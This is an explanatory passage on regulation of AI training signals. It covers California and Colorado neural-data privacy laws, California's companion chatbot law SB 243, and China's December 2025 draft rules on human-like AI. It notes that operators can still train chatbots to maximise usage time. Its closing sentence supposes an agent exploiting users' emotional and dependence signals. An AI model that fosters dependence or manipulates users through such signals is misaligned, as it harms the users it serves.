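Some US states regulate brain signals through their privacy laws. California's Senate Bill 1223, passed in 2024, protects data produced by measuring activity in the nervous system, but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. An EEG recording therefore counts as neural data, but an estimate of mental effort based on mouse movements does not. A Colorado law from the same year covers neural data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people, so it may not apply to EEG data used only to compute a reward.

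California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also remind users at least every three hours to take a break if they know those users are minors. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed it. An operator can therefore follow these disclosure rules and still train its chatbot on how long people keep using it.

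The draft of China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, dealt more directly with training. It would have required providers to get separate consent before training models on users' interactions, and barred them from making dependence a design goal. Companion services would have had to let users leave when they asked. But the draft would also have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence so that they could intervene in extreme cases, which would mean monitoring some of the same signals that an agent could exploit.
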